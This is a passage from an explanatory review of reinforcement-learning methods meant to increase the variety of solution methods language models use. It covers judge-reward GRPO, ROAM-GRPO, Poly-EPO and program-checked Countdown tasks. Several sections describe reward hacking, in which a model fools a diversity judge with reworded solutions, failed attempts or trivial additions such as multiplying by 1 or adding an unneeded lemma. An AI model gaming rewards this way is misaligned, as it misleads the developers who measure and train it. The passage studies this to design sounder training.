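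The result probably isn't just chance, because the coverage of the three judge-reward models is 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations below the average of the three repeated GRPO runs. But each formula has only one reported run, and the held-out judge can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues report a second count by Claude for DQO and DIVER, but not for these three models.

The experiment also covers only one size of model and one in-loop judge. Lee and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 and Claude against human labels but report no such check for Qwen. They considered a proprietary judge too costly for training. At the price they paid for evaluation, judging all 102,400 completions in a 100-step run would cost about $75. The cost would probably be higher in practice, because they paid batch prices and training needs faster verdicts. Still, a stronger in-loop judge seems affordable at this scale, and it might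 be harder to fool.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

| | Hu and colleagues | Li and colleagues, mathematics | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 7–8 billion parameters | 4 and 14 billion | 3 billion |
| In-loop judge | 32 or 72 billion parameters | 4-billion-parameter classifier | 35 billion parameters |
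| Use of rarity | Divides the advantage | Multiplies the reward | Adds to the reward |
| Who counted methods after training | People, on 20 problems | Nobody | A held-out judge, on 150 problems |
| Comparison for that count | Untrained model | None | Untrained model and GRPO |

Lee and colleagues' accuracy results look much like the others. All three of their judge-reward models had a higher pass@1 than GRPO, and the 1/n model also gained 1.8 points on pass@32. A study that reported only these figures could have presented the reward as a modest success, because the loss of methods appeared only when a judge not used in training counted them.

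The counts by people and by GPT-5.2 moved in opposite directions relative to the untrained model. The difference in measures could explain this, since Hu and colleagues let a more accurate model contribute more correct completions. Their reward may also be harder to exploit, because it can't affect a group in which every completion is correct and never gives a correct completion a negative advantage. Their judge was also much larger than the model it judged. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it's unclear which matter.

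### Asking the model for another method

ROAM-GRPO, the method of Duan and Thomson, doesn't wait for a new method to appear in the sample but asks the model for one directly. When all eight completions for a problem are correct, the trainer replaces the usual GRPO update with these steps:

1. It shows the model the first 300 characters of one of its own solutions, labelled as the first method, and has it write a second, different one.
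2. A program checks the answers, and a 9-billion-parameter judge looks for errors in the reasoning.
3. The judge scores how similar each remaining solution's method is to the first, from 0 to 100.
4. The trainer picks the least similar solution and trains the model to produce it from the problem alone. It also trains on the shortest of the original correct solutions, to keep the model from forgetting its usual approach.

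The model never gets a higher reward for a lower similarity score, so it has less direct pressure to fool the judge. But picking the lowest score still favours solutions that the judge wrongly considers different. The standard is also lax, because any score below 95 is acceptable, though 100 means certainly the same method and 50 means unsure. If the model finds nothing new, it may learn a reworded solution.

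Duan and Thomson used Claude Opus 5.5, which had no part in training, to make the final count of methods. On 330 MATH problems, the ROAM-GRPO model used an average of 0.25 more correct methods per problem than the GRPO model. This is better evidence of new methods than a rise in pass@k. It may understate the difference, because the GRPO model had more correct completions, and so more chances to show different methods. At step 6,000, the GRPO model's pass@1 on MATH was 69.7%, compared with 55.5% for ROAM-GRPO.

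That is a lot of accuracy to lose for the added variety. When Claude also counted methods in wrong completions, the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.84, which means much of that variety was in failed attempts.

A delayed version, which starts after 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, did better on a harder test, Omni-MATH. Its best pass@16 was 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. Of the 400 problems, it solved 38 that GRPO missed and missed 19 that GRPO solved. But both pass@16 scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the delayed version's score fluctuated afterwards. On the 130 Omni-MATH problems that both models could solve, the delayed version used only 0.10 more correct methods per problem than GRPO.

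The benefit of teaching alternative methods also depends on whether the model can carry them out. In the imitation experiment by Lee and colleagues, training on different methods instead of different formats raised accuracy by 11.7 points on problems where the small model could use the alternative methods. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could use them, the gain was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

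### Scoring sets of completions

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of completions instead of adding a bonus to each one:

set score = average reward × diversity of methods

The trainer samples a group of completions, and a judge sorts them by method. The trainer then forms many smaller sets from the group and scores each set by multiplying its correctness by its variety. Because of the multiplication, a set of identical correct solutions can't get the top score, and neither can a varied set of failures. The trainer subtracts the average set score from each set's score, and a completion's advantage is the average result for the sets that contain it.

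Suppose a group contains two correct algebra solutions, one correct geometric solution and one failed attempt at a third method. For this example, let diversity be the number of methods in a set divided by the number of completions. The possible pairs then score as follows:

| Pair | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two algebra solutions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algebra and geometry (two such pairs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
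| Any correct solution and the failure (three such pairs) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.67. The geometric solution gets an advantage of +0.17, each algebra solution gets 0, and the failure gets −0.17.

A wrong completion can also get a positive advantage. Suppose the group has three correct algebra solutions and one failed attempt at geometry, and the trainer forms sets of three. The all-algebra set scores 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, while each set containing the failure scores 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The failure's advantage is +0.03, and each correct solution's is −0.01. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a promising method may fail several times before the model learns to use it. But because the objective doesn't require a solution to be correct, a failed one can also benefit when the judge wrongly considers its method new.

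They report pass@k gains of up to 20% over their baselines on mathematics tests, but pass@k does not measure how many methods the model uses. Scoring whole sets changes how the trainer combines correctness and variety, but a judge still measures variety, and the model can learn to fool it.

### Tasks where a program can check the difference

On some tasks, a program can replace the judge. In Countdown, the model must reach a target by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. If the rules allow unused numbers, it can reach 24 from 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 with either 4 × 6 or 3 × 8. A program can check that each equation is correct and compare it with earlier ones. Because it compares only the equations, rewording the explanation earns no novelty reward.

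The program still needs a rule for when two equations count as the same. It should treat 6 × 4 as a repeat of 4 × 6. If it doesn't also remove multiplication by 1, the model can write 4 × 6 × 1 and get a bonus for a trivial change. Unlike a judge's errors, a loophole like this is visible in the rule, and the developer can close it.

The evidence for training with such checks is limited. D'Aliberti and colleagues used them only to measure narrowing. Song and colleagues penalized repeated final answers, but this increased variety only on unsolved problems.

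Duan and Thomson suggest extending ROAM-GRPO to code and to proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but they don't test either. Checking a proof or running a program's tests shows that a solution works, but the trainer would still need a separate rule for deciding whether two working solutions use different methods. For example, the trainer could compare exactly which lemmas two proofs use, but a model could add an unnecessary lemma to make an old proof count as new.
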